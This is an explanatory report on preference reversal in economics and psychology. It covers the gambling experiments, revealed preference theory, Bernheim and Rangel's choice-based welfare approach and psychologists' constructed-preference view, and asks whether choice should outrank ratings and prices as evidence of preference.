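# Whether choice deserves priority over ratings and stated prices as the measure of preference

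## What happens when people choose, rate and price the same things?

A preference is a ranking, so someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use preferences to explain what people do, predict what they will do next and judge whether a policy has left them better off. Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so researchers have to ask for it or infer it from behaviour. Since 1971 they have known that two reasonable ways of asking can produce opposite rankings of the same two options from the same person, a pattern called preference reversal. Anyone who acts on other people's answers, such as a health service or an engineer who trains a computer system on human feedback, then has to decide which answer to use. Economists have traditionally given priority to what people choose, and this report examines whether choice deserves that priority.

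### Four ways of asking

A response mode is the form in which a person expresses a preference. In choice, the person picks one option from a set, usually a pair. In rating, the person places one option at a time on a scale, such as 1 to 9. In pricing, the person states the most they would pay for an option or the least they would sell it for. Researchers take the option with the higher rating or price to be the preferred one. In matching, the person fills in a value the experimenter has left blank so that two options become equally good.

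One gamble, the H bet, offers a high chance of a modest prize (28 chances in 36 of winning $10). Another, the L bet, offers a low chance of a large prize (3 chances in 36 of winning $100). Both pay nothing otherwise. The early papers call them the P bet and the $ bet, respectively. A bet's expected value, its average payout over a great many plays, is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, which is $7.78 for H and $8.33 for L. L is worth slightly more on average, but the values are close enough that a sensible person could choose either bet.

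Most people offered this pair choose H. But when they see the bets one at a time and are asked the lowest price at which they would sell each, most people name a higher price for L. Someone who has just chosen H over L might ask $7 for H and $12 for L.

The same pair can be used for matching. People are asked what prize would make a 3/36 chance of winning it exactly as good as a 28/36 chance of $10. Someone who answers $80 should prefer L, which pays $100, and someone who answers $150 should prefer H. Prices support the same kind of inference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a sure payment of 14 and an even chance of 30. Anyone who values the gamble at less than 14 should take the sure payment, and anyone who values it at more should gamble. A price is in effect a match in which the missing value is a sum of money, and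 Slovic classes it that way in *The Construction of Preference*.

Sellers may ask for more than they would accept, so experimenters often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. The person names a price for a bet, and a random device then produces an offer. If the offer equals or exceeds the price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the person keeps the bet and plays it. Braga explains in *Preference Reversal* (2003) why this rewards honesty. Suppose bet L is worth $9 to someone. If she names $12 and the device offers $10, she keeps a bet she would rather have sold for $10. If she names $6 and the device offers $7, she sells a $9 bet for $7. Naming $9 avoids both mistakes.

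### The early experiments

Reversals came to light because two psychologists, Slovic and Lichtenstein, had predicted them. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (1968, reprinted 2006), they treated a gamble as four features (the chance of winning, the amount to win, the chance of losing and the amount to lose) and studied how people combine these into one judgement. As Slovic later summarised the results, the probabilities had most influence on choices and ratings of attractiveness, while the sums of money had most influence on buying and selling prices. Prices tracked the amount to win when people liked a bet and the amount to lose when they disliked it.

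Ratings were therefore closer to choices than to prices, even though ratings and prices are both numbers. But this evidence concerns which features moved people's answers across many bets, and it does not show that a given person's ratings always agree with their choices. Ratings can also be unstable. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found conditions under which people seemed to add probability and payoff when rating a gamble but to multiply them when pricing it. They also found that the order of the ratings changed when the range of outcomes included zero and negative amounts.

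If probabilities drive choices and payoffs drive prices, it should be possible to build pairs of bets in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built such pairs and ran three experiments with them. In the first, which used imaginary gambling, 173 male students chose between bets with nearly equal expected values and, after about an hour of other work, named a selling price for each bet on its own. At every opportunity, 127 of them reversed, putting a higher price on the L bet whenever they had chosen the H bet. Their preferences had been no weaker when they went on to reverse. On a four-point scale of strength of preference, H choices averaged 3.10 when the student later reversed and 3.06 when the student did not.

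The second experiment replaced selling prices with buying prices, and reversals became less common. Students who imagined selling an L bet had asked on average $3.56 more than its expected value, while those who imagined buying one offered about 4 cents less. A stated price therefore depends considerably on whether people are asked to buy or sell. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the final round counted. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes.

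Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals by assuming that each answer reflects one true preference plus occasional slips. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers H, and let people slip at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25. The three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of *p* fits. The slips would also have had to run overwhelmingly in one direction, since the opposite reversal, choosing L and pricing H higher, was rare whenever people named selling prices.

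Students with imaginary money are an easy target for a sceptic, and the next study went to a casino. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a computer, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer on the balcony of the Four Queens in Las Vegas. Forty-four volunteers, among them seven casino dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot, completed games of one to four hours with their own money. One pair of bets looked like this:

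- H: 11/12 chance to win 12 chips, 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- L: 2/12 chance to win 79 chips, 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets have an expected value of 9 chips. Players chose the two about equally often, yet Slovic reports that 87% of those who chose H asked a higher price for L. Across all the favourable bets, players who had chosen H asked more for L on 185 of 229 occasions, or 81%, though writers often quote the 87% as if it described the whole study. When players had chosen L, they asked more for H 10% of the time.

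The casino game also included unfavourable bets, mirror images of the favourable ones, which players had to either play or pay the dealer to take away. These bets help rule out the explanation that people simply inflate their prices or like to keep playing. With a bad bet, either habit would have worked against the predicted reversal, but the reversal still appeared. In 76% of the cases where players had chosen the bet with the large, unlikely loss, they later offered more to get rid of that bet than to get rid of the one they had rejected.

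### The economists' attempt to make it disappear

Economists took little notice of the effect until two of them, Grether and Plott, tried to get rid of it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws. One was that participants might have behaved strangely because the earlier experimenters were psychologists.

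Grether and Plott's more serious complaint was about money. Most of the earlier bets had been imaginary, and in the 1971 experiment with real payments the students had played for points without knowing the exact exchange rate into dollars. Grether and Plott reused the 1971 bets with two groups. One group received a flat $7 whatever they answered. The other was paid according to one decision drawn at random at the end, so that winnings from one bet could not change a person's attitude to the next. Braga reports that 56% of H choices conflicted with the person's prices in the flat-fee group, compared with 70% in the group with real incentives. A second experiment dropped the language of selling, in case it prompted people to haggle, and asked for the exact amount of money that they would value the same as the bet. Reversals were about as frequent as before.

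Other economists kept trying to eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes and reduced reversals to 45% of H choices, compared with 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Reilly put the cash on the desk in front of each participant, and reversals declined but remained common. According to Slovic, experimenters eventually eliminated them in market settings that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People are seldom asked for their preferences under conditions like these.

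Later writers tend to cite the rates from Study 1 of Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), *The causes of preference reversal*. Participants chose H in 74% of cases but priced it higher in only 34%. In 45% of cases they made the standard reversal, choosing H and pricing L higher, and in 4% they made the opposite one. Playing for real money had no systematic effect. The table lists these rates beside those from the laboratory and the casino.

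| Study | Stakes | Chose H, priced L higher | Chose L, priced H higher | Share of H choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1971, selling prices | imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% | 83% |
| Laboratory 1971, buying prices | imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% | 51% |
| Laboratory 1971, selling prices | real | 32.1% | 4.8% | 56% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | own money | 38% | 5% | 81% |
| Study 1 of 1990 | with and without real money | 45% | 4% | 61% |

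The last column explains some of the confusion in the literature. The same data can give a "reversal rate" of 45% or 61%, depending on whether the writer calculates it over all pairs or only those in which the person chose H. The gap between the third and fourth columns makes the effect hard to dismiss as noise.

The effect also occurs when no gambling is involved. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, participants chose a smaller, sooner payment over a larger, later one 74% of the time, but bid more for the sooner payment only 31% of the time. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports experiments on both gambles and delayed payments, in which choices favoured low risk and short delay while valuations favoured high risk and long delay. Slovic also describes a study in which 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over an upgraded computer but put a higher money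 value on the computer.

### Procedure invariance

These results cast doubt on procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. This assumption seemed so natural that economists rarely stated it. Slovic compares it with weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, a person can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance and see which side drops, which is like choice. Or the person can weigh each object separately on a sliding scale and compare the readings, which is like pricing or rating. The two methods agree for physical objects, and that agreement is a large part of why people believe that objects have a weight.

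The conflict can be set out exactly. Return to the person who chooses H over L and prices H at $7 and L at $12. If procedure invariance holds, a price is worth just as much to her as the bet it stands for. Then:

- $7 is as good as H, by her price for H.
- H is better than L, by her choice.
- L is as good as $12, by her price for L.

The chain implies that $7 is better than $12. Nobody thinks so, so at least one assumption behind the chain must be false. Her preferences may be intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle and don't form a ranking. Or procedure invariance may fail, meaning that the sum she names when pricing a bet differs from the sum she would accept as its equal in a direct choice. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the failure of procedure invariance is the main cause.

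As long as procedure invariance holds, researchers can use whichever response mode is easiest, without deciding which has priority. When it fails, anyone who reports that "people prefer H" has favoured one response mode over another, perhaps without noticing. In the 1990 data, the response mode changes the overall result as well as individual cases, because a clear majority favours H by choice and a clear majority favours L by price.

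### What priority could mean

The claim that choice should have priority over ratings and prices can mean three different things, and people who argue about it do not always say which they mean.

A signal has predictive priority if it best predicts what a person will do. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic call the ability to recover preferences from choices, and then predict choices from those preferences, fundamental to economic analysis. But which signal predicts best may depend on the behaviour one wants to predict. Someone who runs a counter where customers pick one of two tickets would presumably want to know about their choices, while a dealer who buys tickets back from their owners might learn more from stated prices.

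A measure has evidential priority if it gives the best evidence of what a person wants. A measure can predict behavior well and still be poor evidence of this. If a diner always orders the first dish on the menu, her orders are perfectly predictable but reveal almost nothing about her taste in food. Evidential priority also assumes that people have settled wants for their choices, ratings and prices to reveal, which many psychologists doubt.

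A measure of preference has governing priority if it should decide what others do on a person's behalf. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* describes an agent who allocates resources in light of other people's stated preferences, which might come from surveys, online ratings or elections. If different methods give different orderings, the agent needs to know which one to use. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* gives the example of a patient who picks surgery over physiotherapy in a direct choice but would pay more for the physiotherapy. Her doctor might suspect that the price is the better guide to what she wants, and might still book the surgery because the decision about her body is hers to make and she chose surgery. That would be a reason to let her choice govern, but it would leave open whether the choice or the price was better evidence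 of what she wanted.

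## Why do economists treat choice as the best evidence of preference?

Economists who put choice first usually rely on one of four ideas: that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, that choices have consequences, unlike answers on a scale, that choices are what economics has to predict, or that following people's choices respects their judgement about their own lives. One can accept any of these and reject the rest. Preference reversals raise the same difficulty for all four, because when a person's stated price decides what she gets, naming the price is itself a choice.

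### Preference as a summary of choice

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, a measure of satisfaction that economists had long assumed but most thought impossible to observe or quantify. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces what followed. Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from conditions on purchases alone. His main condition was that someone who buys x when she could have had y must not, on another occasion, buy y when she could have had x. Houthakker strengthened the condition in 1950 and showed that anyone who meets the stronger version behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists call this body of work revealed preference theory, and they use it to estimate a utility function from observed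 choices and to predict others.

Someone can use these tools and still believe that preferences are states of mind which choices merely indicate. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) make the stronger claim that one option is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it given the opportunity, so that welfare is "synonymous with choice behavior" (quoted in Schipper, 2009, *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*). They say that other kinds of evidence may inspire a theory but become irrelevant once economists have worked out what the theory implies about choices.

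On this view, choice takes priority by definition. A person who chooses H but rates L higher prefers H, because "prefers H" just means "would choose H". Camerer replies in *The case for mindful economics* that this part of Gul and Pesendorfer's case is only a definition of economics, and that a definition can't be debated. That seems right, since deciding how to use a word doesn't tell a doctor which treatment would leave her patient better off.

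Some critics think the definition fails even on its own terms. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about what the person believed. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would wrongly expect Sam to do it again. Bets with printed odds reduce this problem but don't remove it. A person who asks $12 for L may value it at $12, or she may believe that she is opening a negotiation, and an observer can't tell which from the number alone.

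Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this. Economists do have to refer to a person's mind to describe her options, but Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" and argues that preference itself can remain a pattern in behaviour. On that account, Sam chose what looked like avocado cream, and the choice reveals a preference for avocado cream. This preserves the definition, but it means that choices are not sufficient evidence, because someone would probably have to ask Sam what he thought was on the spoon.

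Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that people sometimes choose what they do not want. One of his examples is a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there were two, she would take one. Her choices violate a consistency condition like Samuelson's, although she isn't confused. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen also described "commitment," in which a person knowingly chooses an option that leaves her worse off than another available option would, perhaps because she thinks it is her duty.

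Defenders of revealed preference can make the guest's choices in the apple example consistent by describing the options more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if economists write every feature of a decision into the options, each option appears in only one decision, and past choices offer little guidance about anything. Finer description does not help with commitment either. A man who spends every weekend nursing an uncle he dislikes may be consistent, and his choices show what he will do next weekend, but they are poor evidence that he is better off for nursing his uncle. Sen's cases show that a choice can be deliberate, consistent and well informed and still be a bad guide to what is good for the person who made it. They do not explain preference reversals,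 since people don't pick H out of good manners.

Defining preference as choice also raises a worry about explanation. Economists often say that someone bought a thing because she preferred it, but if the preference is just the buying, they have said only that she bought it because she bought it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), Vredenburgh replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. She recommends an account on which a theory can explain by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without naming a cause. For example, if diners order the vegetarian dish in forty restaurants, that pattern is some evidence of what they will order in the forty-first. Reversals are awkward for this defence because no single ranking of H and L fits both the person's choice between the bets and the prices she asks for them. A theorist who wants one pattern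 has to mention the response mode (choosing or pricing), which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

Schipper argues that ordinary economics already relies on evidence other than choice. Suppose something inside a closed box selects x over y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, it is better off with x. If someone then opened the box and found a machine, most economists would withdraw the claim about welfare, although the choice has not changed. Schipper adds that no test based on choices could have detected the machine, because for any finite set of options an engineer can build one that makes the same selections as a given human being.

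Schipper also proves that, for any consistent list of axioms about choice, no general procedure can decide for every possible machine whether its choices satisfy them. The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever finish. Schipper constructs a machine that first runs an arbitrary program and makes choices that satisfy the axioms only if the program stops. A procedure that could classify every such machine could therefore also tell whether any program will finish. This result matters less in practice than the closed box, because an economist who studies people can wait until they have answered. The box shows that economists use something other than choices to decide whose choices count.

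In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) challenge the doctrine as a whole, comparing it with behaviourism in psychology, the view that talk of mental states only redescribes behaviour. Psychologists largely abandoned that view after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959. Dietrich and List argue that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Even if choices were the only evidence economists had today, that could change, since other sciences have often found ways to observe what they once could only infer.

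Beck reports several reasons from Thoma's work why economists stay attached to the doctrine. Treating the mind as a closed box keeps economics separate from psychology, protects it from doubtful psychological theories and lets it apply to agents who decide in very different ways. Beck answers that economists can have all of this and still treat a preference as an inner state, defined by the job it does, however the brain does it. Thoma, as he reports her, doubts that people have inner states of the right kind. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste and tea on Tuesday because she wants steady nerves for a meeting. To make her choices consistent, a model gives her a preference between coffee on a free day and tea before a meeting, though she probably never formed one. Beck thinks this argument rests on too narrow an idea of what a mental state can be. But if Thoma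 is right that models assign people rankings they have never worked out, that is a reason for caution about choices as well as ratings, because there may be no finished ranking for either to reveal.

### Consequences and prediction

Many economists would drop the definition and still trust choices more than ratings, because choices have consequences for the person choosing. Someone who picks the wrong bet loses the chance to play the better one, while someone who circles a 7 when 5 would have been more accurate loses nothing, so she has little reason to think hard or to resist the answer that sounds best. Grether and Plott similarly complained that most of the early reversal experiments used imaginary bets.

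This is a good argument, but it favours any answer with consequences, whether or not that answer is a choice. In the first of the 1971 experiments, the students' choices were as hypothetical as their prices. In the Las Vegas casino, players could lose money through their prices as well as their choices. An experimenter could even attach consequences to ratings, by telling participants beforehand that they would play whichever bet they rated higher. The argument therefore favours a real choice over a hypothetical rating, but also a price with money at stake over a hypothetical choice. When a choice and a price both have money at stake and they conflict, as happened in the casino, the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

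People's answers may still be informative when they have nothing at stake. Dietrich and List note that in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi recognised both people's choices and the satisfaction or dissatisfaction they express as indicators of utility. Both can mislead. Paying people gives them a reason to be careful and honest, but someone who has misread the odds can still choose wrongly.

Other economists put choice first because choices are what they want to predict. Camerer agrees that economics should predict important choices, but disagrees about what to predict them from. A company that wants to launch a new kind of gadget, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, has no record of people buying it. Measurements that are not choices might be more useful here than past purchases of other things, which may not help much.

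Camerer's best example concerns ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. In a study he carried out with Hsu and others, the researchers estimated from people's choices how strongly each of them disliked such bets. Those with less aversion also had less activity in part of the right orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. The researchers extended this relationship to zero activity to predict a value of 0.85 for patients with damage in that region. When they later estimated the value from the patients' own choices, they got 0.82. One close match is weak evidence for a general method, and in another study Camerer cites, brain activity improved predictions of purchases only modestly. But the example shows that even if the goal is to predict choices, other choices may not be the best or only data to use, just as doctors use blood pressure to predict heart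 attacks.

Preference reversals also limit what economists can predict from choices, because a utility function that fits most people's choices between H and L will predict the wrong order for most people's selling prices.

### Respect for a person's own judgement

A government that chooses a policy on people's behalf needs predictions and also some idea of what would be good for them. Many economists think that following people's choices is the most respectful way to get that idea. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, says the standard approach assumes that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, that coherent and stable preferences govern her judgements, and that she chooses in order to benefit herself. These premises let an economist answer a hard question, whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich, by answering an easier one, which of the two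 she would choose.

Bernheim gives two reasons to accept the first premise. Norma's life is hers, so her views about it have a special claim, and only she knows how her experiences feel. But he defends only selective deference to choices, meaning that analysts should follow them unless they have evidence that the person misunderstood how her options led to outcomes. Suppose a red box holds apples and a yellow box holds pears. Norma, who likes bananas best, picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Respecting her judgement about fruit does not require giving her the pears, because her mistake was about the boxes.

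In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel suggest a starker principle, that choices may guide policy simply "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect anything underneath. On that principle a rating has no authority, since Norma has not asked for anything by circling a number. But if a choice has authority because it expresses her judgement about her own good, a rating may express that judgement too, and it is less obvious why the choice should outrank it. Bernheim uses self-reported well-being and similar evidence mainly to work out what people would choose if they understood their situation. However, he also doubts that people carry complete "true preferences" in their heads. He thinks they more likely weigh up the different sides of an experience only when some task calls for it, such as making a choice or answering a question. In that case, someone who chooses H and then prices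 L higher may have weighed the bets twice and reached different results, each of which is her own judgement.

The economist Robert Sugden draws a different lesson from inconsistent choices. He would stop trying to infer what is good for people and would instead value their opportunities to make voluntary transactions, whether or not their preferences are stable. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative also has limits. In the case of H and L, Sugden's approach works well when the person can choose for herself, since she can have whichever bet she asks for at the time. It is less useful to a trustee who has room for only one bet in the portfolio and cannot reach the client.

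### When naming a price is a choice

The trustee might decide to follow only the client's choices, but then she needs to know which of the client's answers were choices.

Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme, in which the client sells a bet if a random offer at least matches her price, naming a price settles a whole series of decisions in advance. If she asks $7 for H, she has chosen to take $8 instead of H should the device offer $8. If she asks $12 for L, she has chosen to keep L should the device offer $11. Her answers, together with a liking for more money, then commit her to the following:

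- L instead of $11, by her price for L.
- $11 instead of $8, because it is more money.
- $8 instead of H, by her price for H.
- H instead of L, by her direct choice.

Each of the four steps is a decision with consequences, and together they form a cycle. An economist who looks only at choices therefore still finds the conflict.

In their 1990 experiments, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a scheme that turns stated prices directly into a choice between bets. Participants who played for money made choices and stated prices, knowing that the experimenter would later draw one pair of bets at random. A second random draw decided whether the participant played the bet she had chosen or the one she had priced higher. Economists call this an ordinal payoff scheme, because only the order of the two prices matters. If the draw selects the prices, a participant who asked $7 for bet H and $12 for bet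 L plays L, just as she would if she had asked $1 and $2.

Under this scheme, stating two prices is a way of picking one bet from a pair, with the same bets and stakes as in the direct choice. A person who preferred H could get it in both tasks by choosing it in one and giving it the higher price in the other. Many people still reversed, picking H by one method and L by the other. Because both methods are choices, the instruction to follow choice does not settle which bet they prefer.

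A defender of choice might reply that the person does not experience pricing as a choice between H and L, but looks at one bet at a time and thinks about money. This may well be true, and may partly explain why reversals happen. But it is a claim about what goes on in her mind, which is the kind of evidence Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to exclude.

### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel designed their theory for people whose choices conflict, so it is a fair test of how far deference to choice can go. They describe a choice situation by two things. The first is X, the set of options open to the person. The second is d, which they call the ancillary condition: a feature of the situation that may affect what she picks but that a planner would not treat as part of what she gets. Examples are the order of a list or the presence of a default. C(X, d) stands for the options she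 is willing to pick in that situation, and G for the collection of situations from which the analyst has agreed to take guidance. They then define a relation P\*, read as "unambiguously chosen over":

x P\* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

P\* ranks x above y if she never picks y when x is available. If her choices are consistent in the ordinary way, P\* gives the same ranking as standard revealed preference.

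To apply this to the bets, one has to decide whether the response mode belongs to the option or to the ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the decision for her. H would still offer 28 chances in 36 of $10. Whether she had ticked a box or written down a price would no longer apply, because she would not be the one deciding. The response mode is therefore an ancillary condition. (Someone could insist that "H obtained by choosing" and "H obtained by pricing" are different things. But then "H obtained through a planner" is a third thing, and neither of her answers tells the planner anything about it.)

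For a person who reverses under the ordinal payoff scheme, the two situations are:

- C({H, L}, choosing) = {H}
- C({H, L}, pricing) = {L}

The relation P\* does not rank the two bets. H P\* L is false because she picks L when pricing, and L P\* H is false because she picks H when choosing.

This is different from indifference. If H and L were equally good for her, an extra 10 cents on H, paid whatever happened, would make H better. Here it would not change the result, since she would ask about $7.10 for H and still ask $12 for L. If each certain dollar adds a dollar to her price, H needs roughly $5 more before she picks it by both methods. Bernheim accepts gaps of this kind. If the amount someone would accept for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. That is often good enough,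 since a policy that costs her $6 is bad on either figure, but it doesn't help a trustee who has to pick H or L.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no relation can rank more options than P\* without overruling a choice, meaning without saying that she had a better option than the one she picked in a situation that counts. Any rule that ranks H and L must therefore overrule either her prices, if it puts H first, or her direct choice, if it puts L first.

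The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme gives a less tidy result, because it sets each bet against money and never sets H against L. Bernheim and Rangel show that P\* cannot be circular, but only if G includes choices from every finite set of options, such as the set of H, L, $8 and $11. If she would take L from those four, she picks L while H is available, so H no longer ranks above L. If she would take H, she picks it while $8 is available, so $8 no longer ranks above H, which also breaks the circle. H then stays above L as long as she never takes L from any other set that includes H. The ranking therefore depends on choices that a reversal experiment need not include.

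The remaining option is to remove one of the two situations from G. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the person whether her choice or her prices should count only creates another choice situation. Letting her answer override the others assumes that choices about choices deserve special authority, and trying to justify that by asking her again starts a series of questions with no obvious place to stop. Counting how often she picks each bet doesn't settle the matter either, because an experimenter can create any number of versions of either task, and she may see most clearly in a situation that is rare.

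They also consider keeping only those situations in which a person's choices are consistent with one another. But any single choice is consistent with itself, so someone has to decide how wide a range of choices to compare. For bets, this test might even favour prices, because prices are numbers and a single set of them always puts the bets in order, whereas a person choosing between pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

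Bernheim and Rangel are most confident about disregarding choices people make when they misperceive their options. For example, when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, their choice isn't taken as evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, there would be reason to discount people's stated prices if they misunderstood the pricing scheme, and their choices between bets if they didn't take in the size of the prizes. Evidence of either mistake would come from comprehension tests, psychology or what people say about their own mistakes.

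Only one of Bernheim and Rangel's proposals clearly favours choices between the bets H and L over stated prices as the measure of preference. They suggest that if people take in information more fully when a decision is simple, analysts might give most weight to single choices between two options. They also warn that rankings built only from such choices can contain cycles. Whether the condition holds for bets depends on how people think when they choose and when they price, and counting more of their choices will not settle it.

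## Why do psychologists say that no way of asking is the correct one?

Economists who give most weight to simple choices between two options assume that people see their options clearly when they choose. Many psychologists who have studied how people arrive at choices, prices and ratings have concluded that choosing distorts the answer too. They think each way of asking changes how much weight people give to the features of an option, so no method, including choice, simply reveals a preference that was already there.

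### Three umpires

In 1990, Tversky and Thaler explained the dispute with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes at the start of *The Construction of Preference*. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The umpires stand for three views of preference. People might have values as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. They might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might put a preference together when someone asks for it. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted this last view best. Slovic agrees, at least for options that are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses, surgery and gambles.

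A constructed preference need not be arbitrary. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued that people have settled values only for questions they know well, and must otherwise work out an answer from more basic values. Similarly, *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2006) divides the work into four parts. Someone has to specify the question, and the person answering then has to understand its terms, work out a value for that question, and express it in a public form. A woman asked for her lowest selling price for bet L may know that she likes money and dislikes risk, but she still has to turn that into a dollar amount, perhaps for the first time.

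The claim that every response mode affects the answer does not imply that there is no preference until someone asks. A patient has a temperature even if every thermometer in the hospital is slightly off, and one thermometer may be more accurate than the rest. So a defender of choice could accept that every response mode affects the answer and still maintain that choice comes closest to the truth.

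Preference reversals alone don't establish even the weaker claim that choice has no special standing. When two methods rank the same options differently, at least one of them is wrong, but choice could still be right. Psychologists also need evidence that choosing itself changes how people weigh their options.

### How prices get pulled towards the prize

The evidence against prices came first. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed in 1990 that people give more weight to a feature when it is expressed in the same units as the answer, a tendency called scale compatibility. They argued that converting between units takes effort and introduces mistakes, so a feature that needs converting may lose influence. They also argued that the form of the answer directs attention, so someone asked for a dollar amount looks at the features given in dollars.

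They tested this with six pairs of H and L bets. In three pairs the prizes were money, and in the other three they were things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town. If prices favour L because prices and prizes are both in dollars, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24%, a large drop that the experimenters had predicted, but compatibility between prices and money prizes can't explain the reversals that remained.

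Scale compatibility explains which feature gets extra weight, and anchoring and adjustment may explain how. Slovic and Lichtenstein had suggested early on that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and then lowers it to allow for the chance of not winning. People tend to stop too soon. For the L bet described earlier, a person has to come down from the $100 prize to the expected value of $8.33, and someone who stops at $12 is still 44% too high. For the H bet, the starting point is $10 and the expected value is $7.78, so even someone who makes no adjustment is only $2.22 too high. Adjusting too little can therefore inflate the price of L far more than the price of H.

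Schkade and Johnson looked for this process in 1989, using a computer program that recorded how long each participant looked at the probabilities and at the payoffs. Participants who reversed spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't reverse showed little difference. This doesn't establish that attention caused the reversals, since people may look longer at whatever they have already decided matters. Schkade and Johnson also studied reversals between prices and ratings of attractiveness, and found that people tended to start from the payoff when pricing and from the probability when rating. These reversals became less frequent when the researchers manipulated the starting point in a further experiment, which is better evidence that starting points help to cause them.

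Ratings, then, have an anchor of their own. A scale of attractiveness has a top and a bottom, as a probability does, and people seem to find it natural to map one onto the other. This may be why the ratings in Slovic and Lichtenstein's work resembled choices more than they resembled prices, although people may still reach ratings and choices in different ways.

Prices have a known bias, but the later finding that most reversals come from "overpricing" L doesn't show that choices reveal what a person truly prefers. Slovic points out that overpricing only means naming a higher price than the person's own choices between the bet and cash would support.

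### What choosing does to the most important attribute

By 1975, Slovic had found a bias in choice in experiments that did not involve gambling. He described pairs of baseball players by their batting averages and home runs, and pairs of typists by their speed and accuracy. Participants first filled in values that made the two members of a pair equally good. In a later session, they chose between the members of each matched pair. If the matches were right, the choices should have split about evenly. Instead, participants tended to pick whichever option was better on the more important attribute, such as the player with the higher batting average.

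Tversky, Sattath and Slovic generalised this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) as the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching. One problem concerned road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. Program X would reduce them to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and Program Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When participants chose between the programs, 67% picked X. Other participants saw the problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X.

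The model behind the paper lets the weights depend on the response mode. For an option x with two attributes, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is the more important, a simple version is:

value of x in mode r = a(r) × f(x₁) + b(r) × g(x₂)

The functions f and g turn each attribute into a score, and they stay the same however the question is put. Only the weights a and b change with the response mode. The prominence effect then amounts to:

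a(choice) / b(choice) > a(matching) / b(matching)

In the road problem, suppose that scores rise in proportion to lives saved and fall in proportion to dollars spent. X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life, so anyone who chooses X values a life at more than that. Now suppose the cost of X is missing and a participant fills in $26 million. That is $14 million more than Y costs, so she values each of the 70 extra lives at $200,000. By her match she should reject X at $55 million, but if she is like most people who had to choose, she would pick it.

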